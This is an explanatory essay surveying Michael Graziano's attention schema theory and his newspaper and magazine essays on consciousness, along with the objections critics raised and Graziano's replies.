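# Michael Graziano's essays on consciousness for general readers

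## What did Graziano write for general readers, and what theory do the essays present?

Michael Graziano, a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Princeton University, has explained his theory of consciousness to newspaper and magazine readers since 2013. By consciousness, which he usually calls "awareness", he means subjective experience. Someone looking at a blue sky is aware of the blue and doesn't just register a wavelength, as a light meter would. Graziano's attention schema theory proposes that the brain keeps a simplified description of its own attention, and that people say they have an inner experience because their brains read out that description.

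Graziano spent roughly ten years studying how the brain handles the space around the body and another ten studying how it controls movement, then switched to consciousness in 2008, according to *In Our Heads*, a profile in Princeton's alumni magazine (Bernstein, 2016). His theory reflects this background, since its main concept is one that researchers had long used to explain how the brain controls an arm.

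### The essays in order

Graziano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists his articles for the public. The oldest are a 2010 piece on religion for the John Templeton Foundation and seven Huffington Post columns from 2011, most of them on religion and the soul. The pieces that present or apply the theory start in 2013.

| Year | Outlet | Essays on consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Aeon | "How the light gets out" (August) |
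| 2013 | Huffington Post | "Consciousness and the unashamed rationalist" |
| 2013 | Aeon | "Endless fun: will we ever upload our minds to computers?" |
| 2014 | New York Times | "Are We Really Conscious?" (October) |
| 2015 | Aeon | "Build-A-Brain" |
| 2016 | The Atlantic | "Consciousness is not mysterious" (January); "How phantom limbs explain consciousness"; "Most popular theories of consciousness are worse than wrong" (9 March); "Your brain sees things you don't"; "How consciousness explains ventriloquists and religion"; "A new theory explains how consciousness evolved" (6 June); "Why you should believe in the digital afterlife"; "The brain damage that hides half the world" |
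| 2019 | New Scientist, The Guardian, The Wall Street Journal | "True nature of consciousness"; "What happens if your mind lives forever on the internet?"; "Will your uploaded mind still be you?" |
| 2020 | Institute of Art and Ideas News, The Philosophers' Magazine | "Why you don't know your own mind"; "Explaining consciousness" |

The list omits at least one essay, Graziano's *The science of consciousness must escape the religious dark ages*, written for Oxford University Press's blog. His essays for The Atlantic began with *Consciousness Is Not Mysterious* (2016), which opens with Newton's prisms and the resistance to his account of colour. The date of the evolution essay comes from a biologist's response to it, *Has the evolution of consciousness been explained?* (2016), on Why Evolution Is True.

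The first Aeon essay circulates under two titles. Graziano's CV lists it as "How the light gets out: a new theory of consciousness", while the science site io9 reproduced its opening under the title *How Consciousness Works*. Both names appear in an audio edition, *How the light gets out* (2017), which has the subtitle "how consciousness works and why we believe in ghosts". Boston University's *The 'hard problem' of consciousness* (2013) was already quoting the passage that io9 reproduced on 28 August 2013.

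### From attention to the report of experience

A nervous system takes in far too many signals to process them all equally, so signals compete, and the ones that win get most of the processing. Neuroscientists call this attention, which is something neurons do and is defined without reference to experience. In the Aeon essay, which Gizmodo Australia excerpted at length, Graziano traces the ability to boost urgent signals back to the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, and says that even insects and crustaceans have a basic form of it.

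The brain also has to control its attention, and Graziano explains this using control theory, the study of how one system regulates another. A controller works better if it has an internal model, a simplified and constantly updated set of information about the thing it controls. For example, an autopilot with a model of how the plane responds can anticipate the effect of a correction instead of only reacting to errors after they happen. Graziano's own comparison is to a general with toy armies on a map. The general can plan with the toys because they leave out nearly everything about real soldiers.

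The attention schema is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. It describes what attention is, what it is currently focused on and what tends to follow (the attended thing becomes easier to remember and to act on). It omits neurons, synapses and the competition between signals, because those details don't help the brain control attention.

The last step concerns speech. The parts of the brain that reason and talk can draw on the model but have no access to the machinery under it. So when people describe what is going on inside them, they follow the model and say that something in them has hold of an object, lets them know about it, and isn't made of anything. The brain has no other source to check this against. Graziano wrote in the Aeon essay, as Bernstein quotes it, that subjective experience is "something like a myth that the brain tells itself".

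The second step is probably the weakest. Control theory shows that a model of attention would help, but not that the brain has one; a simple thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the room. Experiments are needed to show whether the brain has such a model. Webb, Kean and Graziano reported in 2016 that people can direct attention to a stimulus they are unaware of, but that this attention is less steady and adapts less well with training. This is what we would expect if the model were missing, but stimuli too weak to reach awareness might also hold attention badly for some more ordinary reason.

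In the Aeon essay, Graziano also sets a test for any theory of consciousness. He calls the route from neurons to consciousness Arrow A, and the route from consciousness back to neurons Arrow B. Most theorists work on Arrow A. But people talk about their experience, talking takes muscles, and neurons drive the muscles, so whatever consciousness is, it has to affect neurons and can't be an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no physical effects. Both arrows are mysterious if consciousness is a non-physical feeling that somehow emerges from the brain, but not if it is information that the brain computes and then reports.

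This may be the best argument in the essay. A defender of epiphenomenalism can answer that the same brain activity causes both the experience and the talk about it, but then people would say they were conscious even if they weren't, and their saying so would be no evidence that they were. The argument doesn't favour attention schema theory in particular, because any theory on which experience just is some brain process accounts for Arrow B equally well.

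### An apple, and a missing arm

A woman who is holding an apple and looking at it can say that it is red, round and shiny, because her visual system has built a model of the apple. She can also say that her arm is out and her fingers are around the apple, because her brain has a model of her body, called the body schema, which it uses to control movement. Unless she has studied anatomy, she can't say how many muscles are at work in her forearm or where they attach to the bone, because the body schema leaves muscles out.

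She is also attending to the apple, and her brain has a model of that attention too. If she is asked what her mind is doing with the apple, she can therefore answer that she is aware of it and has it in mind. Pressed for details, she'll say that this awareness is somewhere inside her, that it reaches the apple in some way, and that it has no weight or substance. On Graziano's account, she is reporting a model that leaves out the mechanism, as she was with her muscles. People don't build a philosophy on being unable to feel where the biceps attaches, presumably because they can look at an arm or open an anatomy book to fill in what the body schema omits, whereas until recently nobody could look at attention.

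The title "How phantom limbs explain consciousness" draws on the comparison with the body schema. In its summary of the theory, The New Yorker wrote that the body schema can mislead a woman who has lost an arm. The model remains after the limb is gone, and what she feels and reports follows the model. This is good support for the general claim that people describe their models rather than the things modelled, but it is a less good picture of awareness. A phantom arm corresponds to nothing, whereas the attention schema, if it exists, describes a real process. The woman with the apple and two intact arms is a closer analogy because the arm she describes exists, even though her account of it is crude.

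### Kevin and the squirrel

Graziano usually introduces his theory to lay audiences with Kevin, a large, hairy orangutan puppet that he voices as a ventriloquist. He begins some lectures and the Aeon essay this way. Kevin challenges the theory by claiming to be conscious even though he has no brain. Everybody knows there is nothing inside Kevin, but Graziano says they still get the impression that the puppet has a mind. Graziano concludes that human brains automatically attribute awareness to things, and proposes that the same machinery attributes awareness to its owner.

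H. Louden Kiracofe wrote in a letter beneath Bernstein's profile that he had never thought a puppet was aware of anything. Even if most people do see a puppet as aware, Kevin shows only that people over-attribute awareness to others. Graziano's further claim, that awareness of one's own experience is the same kind of attribution, needs evidence about brains.

There is some evidence for the theory. The temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back and side of the brain, becomes active when people in a scanner judge what a cartoon face is aware of. Bernstein reports that when Graziano's team disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, they also disturbed the subjects' own awareness. Damage there can cause hemispatial neglect, in which a patient loses awareness of one side of space and, when drawing a clock, crowds all the numbers onto the other side. Such a patient may still flinch from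 a ball coming from the neglected side, which Graziano takes to mean that attention still works and only the brain's model of it is lost. Many neurologists describe neglect as a failure of attention itself, which would undermine his inference. One region can also serve two purposes without running the same computation for both. The evidence does at least answer a complaint in NeuWrite West's *Thinking about Thinking*, a neuroscientist's response to one of the articles, that the theory doesn't specify a brain area.

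One of Graziano's colleagues had a patient who was certain that he had a real squirrel in his head. When someone pointed out that this made no sense, the man replied that science can't explain everything, according to Brain Science Podcast's *Consciousness as Social Perception (BSP 108)*. The useful question is why his brain had concluded that the squirrel was there, rather than how it got in. Graziano wants scientists to treat consciousness the same way, by asking how a brain comes to describe itself as having a non-physical inner essence.

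The patient's story is memorable, but it makes the theory sound more sceptical than it is. His belief was a malfunction that corresponded to nothing real, whereas the attention schema is supposed to be healthy, useful and common to everybody, and to track something real.

### The hard problem and the "phlegm theories"

The squirrel story addresses the question of why any of the brain's information processing comes with experience, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem in 1995. He distinguished it from the question of how a brain takes in, stores and uses information, which he called "easy" because ordinary science can work on it. The hard problem would seem to remain even after neuroscientists had traced every signal.

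In the Aeon essay, Graziano suggests that the labels "easy problem" and "hard problem" are the wrong way round. He argues that the easy problem is extremely hard because the brain's computations are so vast, while working out how a brain attributes awareness to itself is a limited task. But Chalmers asked why there is experience, and Graziano is asking why brains attribute it to themselves. Readers who think an answer to Graziano's question would leave nothing more to explain will consider the hard problem dissolved, while others will think he has avoided it.

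He has been impatient with people in the second group. The Aeon essay drew about 400 comments, and about a week later he replied in his Huffington Post piece, *Consciousness and the Unashamed Rationalist*. He wrote that nearly all the hostile comments were a pushback against rationalism, and that even scientists in the field start from "an assumption of magic". Some critics surely did assume magic, but the objection in the previous paragraph is only a doubt about whether two questions are the same.

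Graziano's *Most Popular Theories of Consciousness Are Worse Than Wrong* (2016) is his fullest attack on other theories for a magazine audience. Medieval doctors blamed laziness on a build-up of phlegm. He argues that this explanation is worse than false because it sounds right, phlegm being heavy and slow, but explains nothing. He thinks consciousness research is full of such theories. His 2013 book, excerpted in *What Is Consciousness?*, makes the same complaint with a story about a father at a magic show who asks his small son how the trick works. The boy says that the magician makes it happen. In Graziano's view, most theories of consciousness give the same kind of answer, naming some feature of the brain as the source of consciousness without explaining how it produces it.

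According to Conscious Entities' *Phlegm theory* (2016), a philosophy blogger's review, the Atlantic essay has two main targets. One is the idea that rhythmic brain activity produces consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons pass and hold information better when they fire in synchrony, and that consciousness might come from many neurons oscillating together. Graziano accepts that synchrony may well improve signalling, but asks why better signalling should feel like anything. The reviewer agrees, and adds that nobody explained why 40 hertz, the favoured frequency, was special compared with 30 or 50. The complaint is fair against anyone who offered oscillations as the whole answer. But the proposal could still be correct and useful as a guess about which brain activity accompanies consciousness, even if it explains nothing, and Graziano allows that oscillations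 might be a precondition.

Graziano's criticism of integrated information theory, his other target, is weaker. Giulio Tononi's theory identifies consciousness with information that a system holds as a whole and that its parts, taken separately, do not. Graziano objects that adding more integrated information gives no reason for an inner feeling to appear. But Tononi and his colleagues take the existence of experience as an axiom rather than trying to derive it. They list its essential properties and work back to what a physical system would need in order to have them. One can reject the axiom, as Graziano in effect does, but that is a disagreement about where to begin. Calling the theory empty goes a bit too far, since its claims about the amount and character of experience could turn out to be false. Jochen, a commenter on the review, argued that the theory is at least an attempt to explain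 why experience seems unified and private, but conceded that it still doesn't explain why there should be anything it is like to be such a system.

Graziano has also complained about global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's proposal that pieces of information compete to be made available throughout the brain. His academic writing is gentler. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) try to reconcile the attention schema theory with the global workspace and with higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain forms a further thought about it. Even in the 2013 book, he says that his approach combines the strengths of earlier ones. The least fair part of the book is its history. Graziano says Descartes believed the mind was a magic fluid stored in the brain, but Descartes held that thinking substance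 takes up no space. He also says Kant attributed the mind's inborn forms to a divine act, an explanation that Kant considered and rejected.

The reviewer at Conscious Entities wasn't sure that attention schema theory passes the test its rivals fail, and worried that a brain misled by its own models might be one more idea that merely feels explanatory. Graziano doesn't try to explain how brain activity becomes experience, so the theory fails if that is the test. It does offer a mechanism for why people insist that they have experience, and most of its rivals offer little on that question. His complaint about phlegm therefore carries weight only for readers who have already accepted his change of question. Even they can still ask, as another commenter, Tom Clark, asked him, why a model of this kind would make people think the world appears to them in qualities, such as colours, that they can't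 break down any further. A sketch of attention might explain the feeling of having the apple in mind, but it is harder to see how it explains the apple's redness.

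## Does "Are We Really Conscious?" deny that people have experiences?

"Are We Really Conscious?" appeared on the New York Times website on 10 October 2014 and in the paper's Sunday Review two days later. Readers disagreed almost as much about what Graziano was claiming as about whether he was right. Some took him to mean that nobody has experiences, and others that experience is real but unlike what people suppose. He wrote sentences that support each reading.

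### The argument in order

Graziano begins with three questions about the human condition, two of which he considers answered. Copernicus showed that humans are not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that they are a twig on the tree of evolution. The third is how the mind relates to the physical world. A computer with a camera can process wavelengths and work out that grass is green, but people also experience the greenness. Graziano thinks no theory of this additional experience has held up scientifically, and he suggests that people don't have inner feelings "in the way most of us think we do".

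He then draws an analogy with white light. Scholars before Newton could have argued endlessly about what purifies white light of its colours, but nothing does, because white light is a mixture of all the colours. The idea that it is pure came from the human visual system. Graziano thinks people who ask how the brain produces subjective experience are making the same mistake, taking a feature of the brain's description for a feature of the world and looking for the process behind it.

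Graziano argues that the brain builds models of things, and that these models are often inaccurate. In his view, when people look inward and seem to find awareness, including the way green looks or pain feels, they are consulting these models and getting wrong information. Looking again won't correct the error, because introspection always relies on the same models. He therefore answers "It doesn't" to the question of how a brain gets from processing information to being subjectively aware of it.

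Graziano anticipates the objection that a mistaken impression of awareness is still an impression, and that having an impression seems to be a way of being aware. He replies that "there is no subjective impression" either, and that the brain is a device that contains only information. In his example, a person looks at a red apple, and the brain computes information about the colour, about the self, and about a "physically incoherent" property called subjective experience. The parts of the brain that draw conclusions combine this information and infer that there is a me, that there is a red thing nearby, and that I am having an experience of it. Any brain with that information would reach the same conclusions.

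The rest of the essay, reprinted at length in Bownds's *Are we really conscious?* (2014), explains why a brain would spend energy computing information about a property it doesn't have. Wavelength is real, and colour is the brain's approximate, slightly wrong model of it. Graziano proposes that awareness is the same kind of model of attention. The model helps the brain control attention and predict what other creatures will do. He adds that awareness "is not an illusion. It's a caricature", because attention does exist.

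### From an inaccurate model to no experience

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. People believe they have subjective experience because they find it when they introspect.
2. Introspection gives access to the brain's internal models and to nothing else.
3. Those models are simplified and partly wrong.
4. One of them describes attention, a physical process, as a non-physical inner experience.
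5. Introspection can't correct that description, because it always returns to the same model.
6. A brain with this model would be certain that it had subjective experience, whether or not it did.
7. Therefore there is no subjective experience, only information.

Premises 1 to 5 support 6 fairly well, but 7 doesn't follow. A brain that describes experience inaccurately may still have experiences, just as a witness who gets a car's colour wrong may still have seen a car. Graziano was more careful with an academic audience. *Consciousness Engineered* (Graziano, 2016), written for a philosophy journal, includes a four-point summary that concludes only that such a brain would *claim* to have a subjective mental experience.

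The missing premise is probably an appeal to simplicity. If the models explain everything people say and believe about experience, there may be no need to suppose that experience exists as well. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* collects arguments for illusionism, including the argument that a world without felt qualities is simpler and has no hard problem. I think most of the dispute is about whether experience is a hypothesis or part of the data. Simplicity is a good reason to drop a hypothesis, but most of Graziano's critics regard experience as what a theory was supposed to explain, and dropping data is not a legitimate way to simplify a theory.

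The claim that the model describes attention as non-physical also has a gap. The philosopher François Kammerer asked why a model that merely leaves out neurons should make people insist that awareness isn't physical, rather than leave them with no opinion. Graziano (2019) answered in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* with the example of a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the touch contains nothing about taste, yet nobody thinks the touch has an unidentified taste. Taste doesn't apply to it, just as weight and texture don't seem to apply to awareness. This is a plausible account of why awareness seems non-physical. But a model of attention isn't wrong about experience just because it omits neurons, any more than a model of touch is wrong because it omits taste. The Times essay says that the models give people wrong information about awareness, and omissions alone don't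 show that.

Graziano can call awareness a caricature of something real and still hold that the inner feel of seeing red or being in pain doesn't exist. In *Poor title edition* (2014), a blogger set the line about caricature beside "there is no subjective impression" and asked which one Graziano meant. He could have meant both. A caricature of a politician shows a real person, but with a nose bigger than anyone has. Here the drawing is the brain's model, the politician is attention, and the nose is the inner feel. Most readers who wanted reassurance were presumably worried about the inner feel.

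### The Newton story again, in The Atlantic

Graziano reused the comparison in January 2016 to open "Consciousness Is Not Mysterious". This time Graziano gives more of the history. Scholars had thought of white light as pure and heavenly, and of coloured light as white light that worldly surfaces had contaminated, so that the way white light got dirty was a "hard problem" of its day. (The history is shaky. Graziano has Newton doing the prism experiments at 17, when he was in his twenties, and credits him with the eye's three receptor types, an idea usually associated with Thomas Young in the early 1800s.)

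The Atlantic essay also offers a mechanism for the mistake. The visual system encodes white as zero on its colour channels and high on its brightness channel, a combination that no physical light has. In the essay's account, the code is this crude because accuracy takes energy and computing time, and a brain needs only enough information about the world to guide behaviour. These points make it easier to believe that a healthy brain could be systematically wrong about itself.

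The comparison between white light and consciousness is still not close. White light went on looking pure after Newton showed that it is a mixture, so the purity could be attributed to how people see light rather than to the light itself. With consciousness, how things seem is itself the puzzle, and there is no second observer to attribute the seeming to. Graziano comes close to granting this when he writes that the fact that the inner feeling seems like anything "is the thing itself—the seeming". Yet he is blunter in this essay than in the Times, writing that consciousness "doesn't happen" and is "a mistaken construct". His critics quoted those words against him four years later.

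### What the first readers objected to

The economist Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014) on the day the Times essay appeared in print, and judged that Descartes had won the argument outright. He pointed out that white light exists even though no single energy transition produces a photon of it. Consciousness could likewise exist even if it is the mind's rough model of its own attention.

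DeLong is right that the analogy with Newton doesn't establish Graziano's claim that there is "no subjective impression". Newton corrected a belief about white light without showing that the light was unreal. Graziano could reply that experience corresponds to the *purity* of white light, which really was unreal, and that attention corresponds to the light itself. But he would need an argument for matching them that way, which the analogy doesn't provide.

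Several readers thought the essay refuted itself. A blogger quoted in *A mind on vacation …* (2014) argued that Copernicus, Darwin and every neuroscientist relied on what they consciously observed, so if Graziano is right, there is no evidence that people even have brains. A letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly about the magazine's earlier profile made a similar point, comparing Graziano's view to a teenager who declares independence while his parents feed and house him. This objection fails because astronomers need accurate information about the planets, and Graziano doesn't deny that they get it. A camera on a telescope can record the moons of Jupiter whether or not it experiences them.

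The paradox that Graziano raised against himself fails for a similar reason. A satnav can place a car in the wrong street without being under any impression, so a system can hold false information and have no experience without contradiction. Being in pain doesn't seem much like being a satnav with a bad map, which is a reason to doubt Graziano's conclusion but doesn't make it incoherent.

Bob Somerby, who writes the media blog The Daily Howler, found the essay unintelligible. In *Supplemental* (2014) he wrote that none of the millions of people who saw the paper had any idea what Graziano was talking about, and that Wittgenstein's later work was aimed at just this sort of statement. He exaggerates, since plenty of readers managed to paraphrase the essay. But he noticed that Graziano starts with a heavily qualified claim, that people lack inner feelings "in the way" they think, and soon makes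 the much stronger claim that the brain doesn't become subjectively aware of information. He also complained that in ordinary English people become aware of things and brains don't. Graziano could fix that problem by rewording his sentences, but to fix the jump between the two claims he would have to choose one of them.

Two other critics were more concerned with how the essay describes human beings. Wesley J. Smith, in National Review's *Big Brained Scientist Says We Aren’t Conscious*, objected to calling humans a "twig" and replied that only humans are rational, create things and act as moral agents. That can all be true without contradicting Darwin, whose claim was about ancestry. A species can share its ancestry with others and still do things that none of them can.

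Deepak Chopra, the physician and bestselling author, compared Graziano's answer to solving gender inequality by saying that women don't exist. His Beliefnet piece, *Memo to Neuroscience* (2014), makes five points about the essay. One is that photons have no colour until a nervous system processes them, which is more or less Graziano's own view. A better point is that information needs a mind to give it meaning, as the Mozart symphonies on a disc mean nothing to the disc. In the engineer's sense, though, information only requires that one thing vary reliably with another and that some further process use it. A brain meets that condition without a listener inside. Chopra could still ask why information used in this way should amount to understanding or experience, and the essay's only answer is to deny the experience.

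Letters to the Times accused Graziano of "explaining consciousness away", according to Bownds, a biologist who blogs about the mind. Bownds thought that Graziano was describing the physical process that makes up experience and did not mean to dismiss experience itself. He blamed the reaction on missing qualifiers and suggested adding "in the way we commonly suppose" to the headline and after "there is no subjective impression". *Poor title edition* also criticized the headline and proposed "What Are We Really Conscious Of?"

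Graziano may not have chosen the provocative headline, since newspaper writers usually don't, but he wrote the sentences in the body. By adding a qualifier, Bownds changes what those sentences mean and ends up defending a better argument than the one in the newspaper. If people do have subjective impressions, only different from the ones they suppose, then "It doesn't" is the wrong answer to the question of how a brain becomes aware.

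An anonymous researcher commenting under Graziano's post asked whether a few lines of code telling a program "you exist and are conscious" would make it conscious. Graziano later gave a partial answer in the 2019 paper, using the example of a girl who pretends to be a puppy. She says "I'm a puppy", but her body schema, her eyesight and her memory of eating breakfast with a spoon all contradict this. If someone could alter all of those, she would have no way of knowing that she wasn't a puppy, and she would believe she was one as firmly as other children believe they are human. A line of code is like the girl's game, whereas an attention schema would be like the altered brain. The example explains very well how a system could be convinced that it has experience, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question about what would make that true.

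### The exchange with Bernardo Kastrup

After Graziano's 2019 New Scientist essay, the philosopher and computer scientist Bernardo Kastrup accused him, in *The desperate art of obfuscation* (2019), of changing the subject halfway through. He argued that Graziano defines consciousness as subjective experience but then explains how a brain models itself. Kastrup doubts that his cats ponder their ethereal selves but thinks it hurts them when he steps on a tail, so a theory of self-models would leave out their pain.

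The cat example is less damaging than it looks, because Graziano says in *Consciousness Engineered* that the attention schema works below the level of thought and language, and that a rat could have one. So a cat could have one too, without pondering anything. The charge of changing the subject is fair against the New Scientist essay as Kastrup describes it. It resembles the doubt about replacing Chalmers's question with an easier one.

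The two then debated the question on the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas in January 2020. In *The Mysterious Disappearance of Consciousness*, Kastrup asked what sort of conscious inner dialogue could convince people that they have no conscious inner dialogue. Graziano replied in *Why you don’t know your own mind* that he had never said that consciousness doesn't exist, or that walking into a wall is "ethereal". He did claim to know for certain that the consciousness people have differs from the one they think they have, because they know about it only through a simplified model, just as they know about a chair in front of them.

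In *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness*, Kastrup responded by quoting Graziano's earlier statement that "consciousness doesn't happen" and asking how it could be consistent with Graziano's later denial. Kastrup is right about the quotation. Graziano did write it, and in his reply he retreats to the weaker claim without admitting that he made the stronger one.

Graziano attributed the hostility to a political divide between mystics and materialists. *Understanding consciousness*, a letter defending him in Princeton Alumni Weekly, had similarly described his critics as people protecting the "ghost in the machine". This explanation fits Chopra well enough, but not DeLong, who accepted for the sake of argument that awareness is a model of attention and denied only that this makes it unreal.

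Keith Frankish, the philosopher who did most to establish the name "illusionism", also replied to Kastrup, more carefully. In *The demystification of consciousness*, published in IAI News, he says that people obviously see, hear and feel pain, and that illusionists reject only a certain conception of what this involves. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) describes the view as denying the "phenomenal properties" that philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious. Graziano could hold both of his positions by denying these properties while accepting that people feel pain. His 2014 essay would have been clearer if he had said so.

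### An illusionist who dislikes the word

In 2016 Graziano gave three objections to the word "illusion", and said they concerned its rhetorical effect, not the underlying concepts. People think an illusion is something that isn't there, but attention is there. They think it is a mistake, but a simplified model is working as it should. And they think somebody has to experience it, which makes the idea sound circular. By 2019 he had distanced himself a little more, writing that his theory might not fit perfectly among illusionist theories because it explains how a machine makes claims, not how a brain generates experiences or illusions.

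In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) accepts the illusionist label, though he thinks "caricature" might be a better word. He compares people's reports of consciousness to a house photograph that has been photocopied too many times. The image is small, flat and smudged. No house like that exists, but the image shows a real house, and the scientist's job is to work out which one.

He considers six candidates for what lies behind people's reports of experience. One is a non-physical essence, which he rejects. Another is nothing at all, which would make consciousness a pure fiction. He calls this view hard illusionism and thinks it unlikely, because he doubts that evolution would have built such an elaborate model of nothing into almost every human brain. The remaining candidates are integrated information, the global workspace, attention, and a deeper kind of selective processing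 that he thinks the other three partly describe. The paper therefore contradicts the most extreme reading of the Times essay, since Graziano thinks that something real and physical lies behind the reports.

The paper's best new argument is that having something in the brain doesn't explain knowing about it. A brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, but nobody can introspect and report on it, because the brain doesn't turn that pattern into information that thought and speech can use. So it isn't enough to say that people believe they are conscious because they are. The blog post *Graziano’s non-mystical approach to consciousness* (2022) summarises an earlier statement of the principle, that nobody can hold a belief or talk about it unless the belief exists as information.

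That seems right, and it means that strong conviction alone doesn't settle what experience is like. Graziano also says that the conviction is not evidence that people have experience at all. Whether it is evidence depends on what causes the model. If experience is a physical process that the brain detects and describes, then people's reports of experience are evidence that it exists, even if they are imprecise.

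Graziano also writes that there are now only two kinds of explanation for consciousness, magic and illusionism. He can say this because he defines illusionism broadly, as the view that consciousness is not exactly what people think it is. Anyone who believes that experience is a brain process and that introspection is fallible would count as an illusionist. Illusionism in this sense is hard to deny, but it no longer supports the disputed claim in the Times that there is no subjective impression.

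The remaining objection, which Chalmers has put in two premises, is about pain. People sometimes feel pain, and if the strong form of illusionism is true then nobody does, so the strong form is false. Frankish, in *Not Disillusioned*, replies that arguments of this kind beg the question, since the dispute is over whether experience involves phenomenal properties or only seems to. He has a point if "feel pain" already means having a private quality of the sort he rejects. But most people who say that a pin hurts have no theory of private qualities, and they are more certain that it hurts than they could be of any premise about internal models.

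Graziano accepted in 2020 that there is nothing ethereal about getting stuck by a pin. If he means that it hurts, in the sense that the letter writers were angry at him for denying, he should withdraw "there is no subjective impression". If he means only that the brain contains information that makes people say and believe that it hurts, the letter writers understood him correctly. In the 2024 paper he says that asking where in the system consciousness resides is a badly formed question, which doesn't settle which of the two he means.

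## Does the Atlantic essay explain how consciousness evolved?

Graziano's theory is that experience is the brain's description of its own attention. In *A New Theory Explains How Consciousness Evolved*, published in The Atlantic in June 2016, he discusses when animals began to make that description and how it helped them. He concludes that, if the theory is right, consciousness developed gradually over the past half billion years and a range of vertebrates have it. He says nobody has determined yet whether the theory is right.

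### From the hydra to human speech

| Step | Date in the essay | Basis for the date | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons compete, and strong signals suppress weak ones | 700 to 600 million years ago | Arthropod eyes do this; the hydra, a relative of jellyfish, apparently doesn't | The most useful signals guide behaviour |
| The tectum controls overt attention centrally | About 520 million years ago | All vertebrates have a tectum, and no known invertebrate does | The animal points its eyes, ears and nose at what matters |
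| The wulst, which became the cortex in mammals, controls covert attention | 350 to 300 million years ago | Reptiles, birds and mammals all have some version of it | Responses become more flexible, and the animal can store an event for later |
| Animals model the attention of others | Soon after the wulst | Dogs and crows both seem to track what others are aware of | They can predict what others will do |
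| Humans talk about consciousness | At least 70,000 years ago | All the human groups that dispersed around then have sophisticated language | People can compare notes |

Graziano introduces internal models through the tectum, a structure that often covers the top of the brain. If you move your eyes to the right, the scene should shift to the left across your retinas by a predictable amount. The tectum predicts this shift and compares it with the signals that arrive, so the brain can check that the movement is going as planned. Its internal model covers the eyes, the head and other large parts of the body, and Graziano writes that a frog "has a pretty good simulation of itself."

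Covert attention is harder to model because nothing moves when a person concentrates on a memory or on something behind their back. Graziano argues that the cortex still needs a model, the attention schema, to control these shifts of attention.

He then imagines a crocodile with a speech device that can read the attention schema in its wulst. The crocodile reports that it has something intangible inside it, which isn't an eyeball, a head or an arm. This thing takes hold of one item after another and lets the crocodile understand, remember and respond. Graziano says the crocodile would be wrong, since covert attention consists of neurons and signals, but that its mistake is the origin of consciousness.

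Much of this account depends on the speech device. A crocodile's schema might contain only something like "processing is now on the left, so expect to remember what is there". To turn that into "I've got something intangible inside me", the device has to supply a concept of the intangible, and probably a concept of "I".

Graziano was more careful in *From Sponge to Human* (Graziano and Webb, 2017), written for a neuroscience reference work. He and Webb say that the wulst's role in controlling attention is unknown, and they call the attention schema in reptiles and birds a speculation. They also say that almost every animal with a nervous system should have some simple attention schema, so having one isn't enough for consciousness, which depends on what information the schema contains. They think the tectum's model contains too little information, and that most people wouldn't recognize what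 frogs and fish have as experience.

Graziano's dates have also changed. In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014), he put the hydra's split from other animals at roughly 550 million years ago, and suggested that animals may have begun attributing awareness to each other on a large scale only with the primates, about 65 million years ago. He allowed that it could have happened much earlier. By 2017, he and Webb were suggesting at least 350 million years ago, because dogs, primates and crows may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. But crows and dogs could have evolved their social skills separately, just as birds and bats separately evolved flight.

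### Ghosts, gods and Terri Schiavo

Graziano thinks evolution left humans quick to perceive minds, even in storms, dolls and empty rooms. Justin Barrett, a psychologist of religion, called this tendency the hyperactive agency detection device. One explanation is that mistaking rustling grass for a lion is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. Graziano thinks the main reason is social. Humans benefit from reading each other's minds, so they evolved to be very sensitive to signs of a mind and sometimes perceive one that isn't there, such as a ghost.

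In a companion essay from May 2016, *How Consciousness Explains Ventriloquists and Religion*, Graziano illustrates this with the case of Terri Schiavo. After she had a heart attack in 1990, her doctors said she was in a vegetative state and would not recover. Her parents were certain she was still conscious and fought her husband in court for years to keep her feeding tube in. She died in 2005, and the autopsy found that nearly all the pyramidal neurons in her cortex, the cells that carry signals over long distances, were gone. Graziano argues that her parents perceived a mind in her rather than reasoning their way to a belief, much as people see a blue car and can't choose to see a green bird instead. He thinks the same mechanism is at work when an audience perceives a mind in a puppet or a believer senses God.

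The comparison with the car is too strong. Everybody sees the blue car, but Schiavo's doctors looked at the same woman as her parents and did not conclude that she was conscious. Her parents' love and hope presumably contributed to the difference. Puppets are a better example because the audience has nothing at stake, although a puppet fools people in more than one way. In *How ventriloquism works*, an article for children, Graziano (2014) distinguishes the social illusion from "visual capture", which makes the voice seem to come from the puppet's mouth.

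The theory might explain why people so easily believe in gods, but it can't show whether they are right, because people use the same mechanism to perceive each other's minds, and those perceptions are nearly always correct.

Graziano also compares human consciousness to a peacock's tail. Birds use their tails for balance, and the peacock's took on a second use in display. He thinks awareness likewise began as a way of keeping track of oneself and became, in humans, a way of binding people together. This is a sensible guess about how a trait could change function. But biologists can count how many mates a peacock attracts, and it is hard to think of a similar measurement for people's tendency to see minds in rivers.

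### Jerry Coyne's objection

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne responded to the June essay in a July 2016 post on his website, Why Evolution Is True. He thought Graziano was right to look for an advantage at each step, as Darwin did for the eye, and he found the steps clear until consciousness appeared. There, he wrote, Graziano dodged the problem. The crocodile's speech is already that of a conscious being, and Graziano doesn't explain why an attention schema would produce one. A computer could do everything in the sequence, including predicting what others will do, without being conscious, and Coyne thought self-driving cars already handled the attention part.

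He added that consciousness might be a by-product of brains reaching a certain complexity. Natural selection would then explain the brains, and there would be no separate advantage of consciousness to look for. (Coyne himself suspects that consciousness did evolve for its advantages. He only complains that Graziano didn't consider the alternative.)

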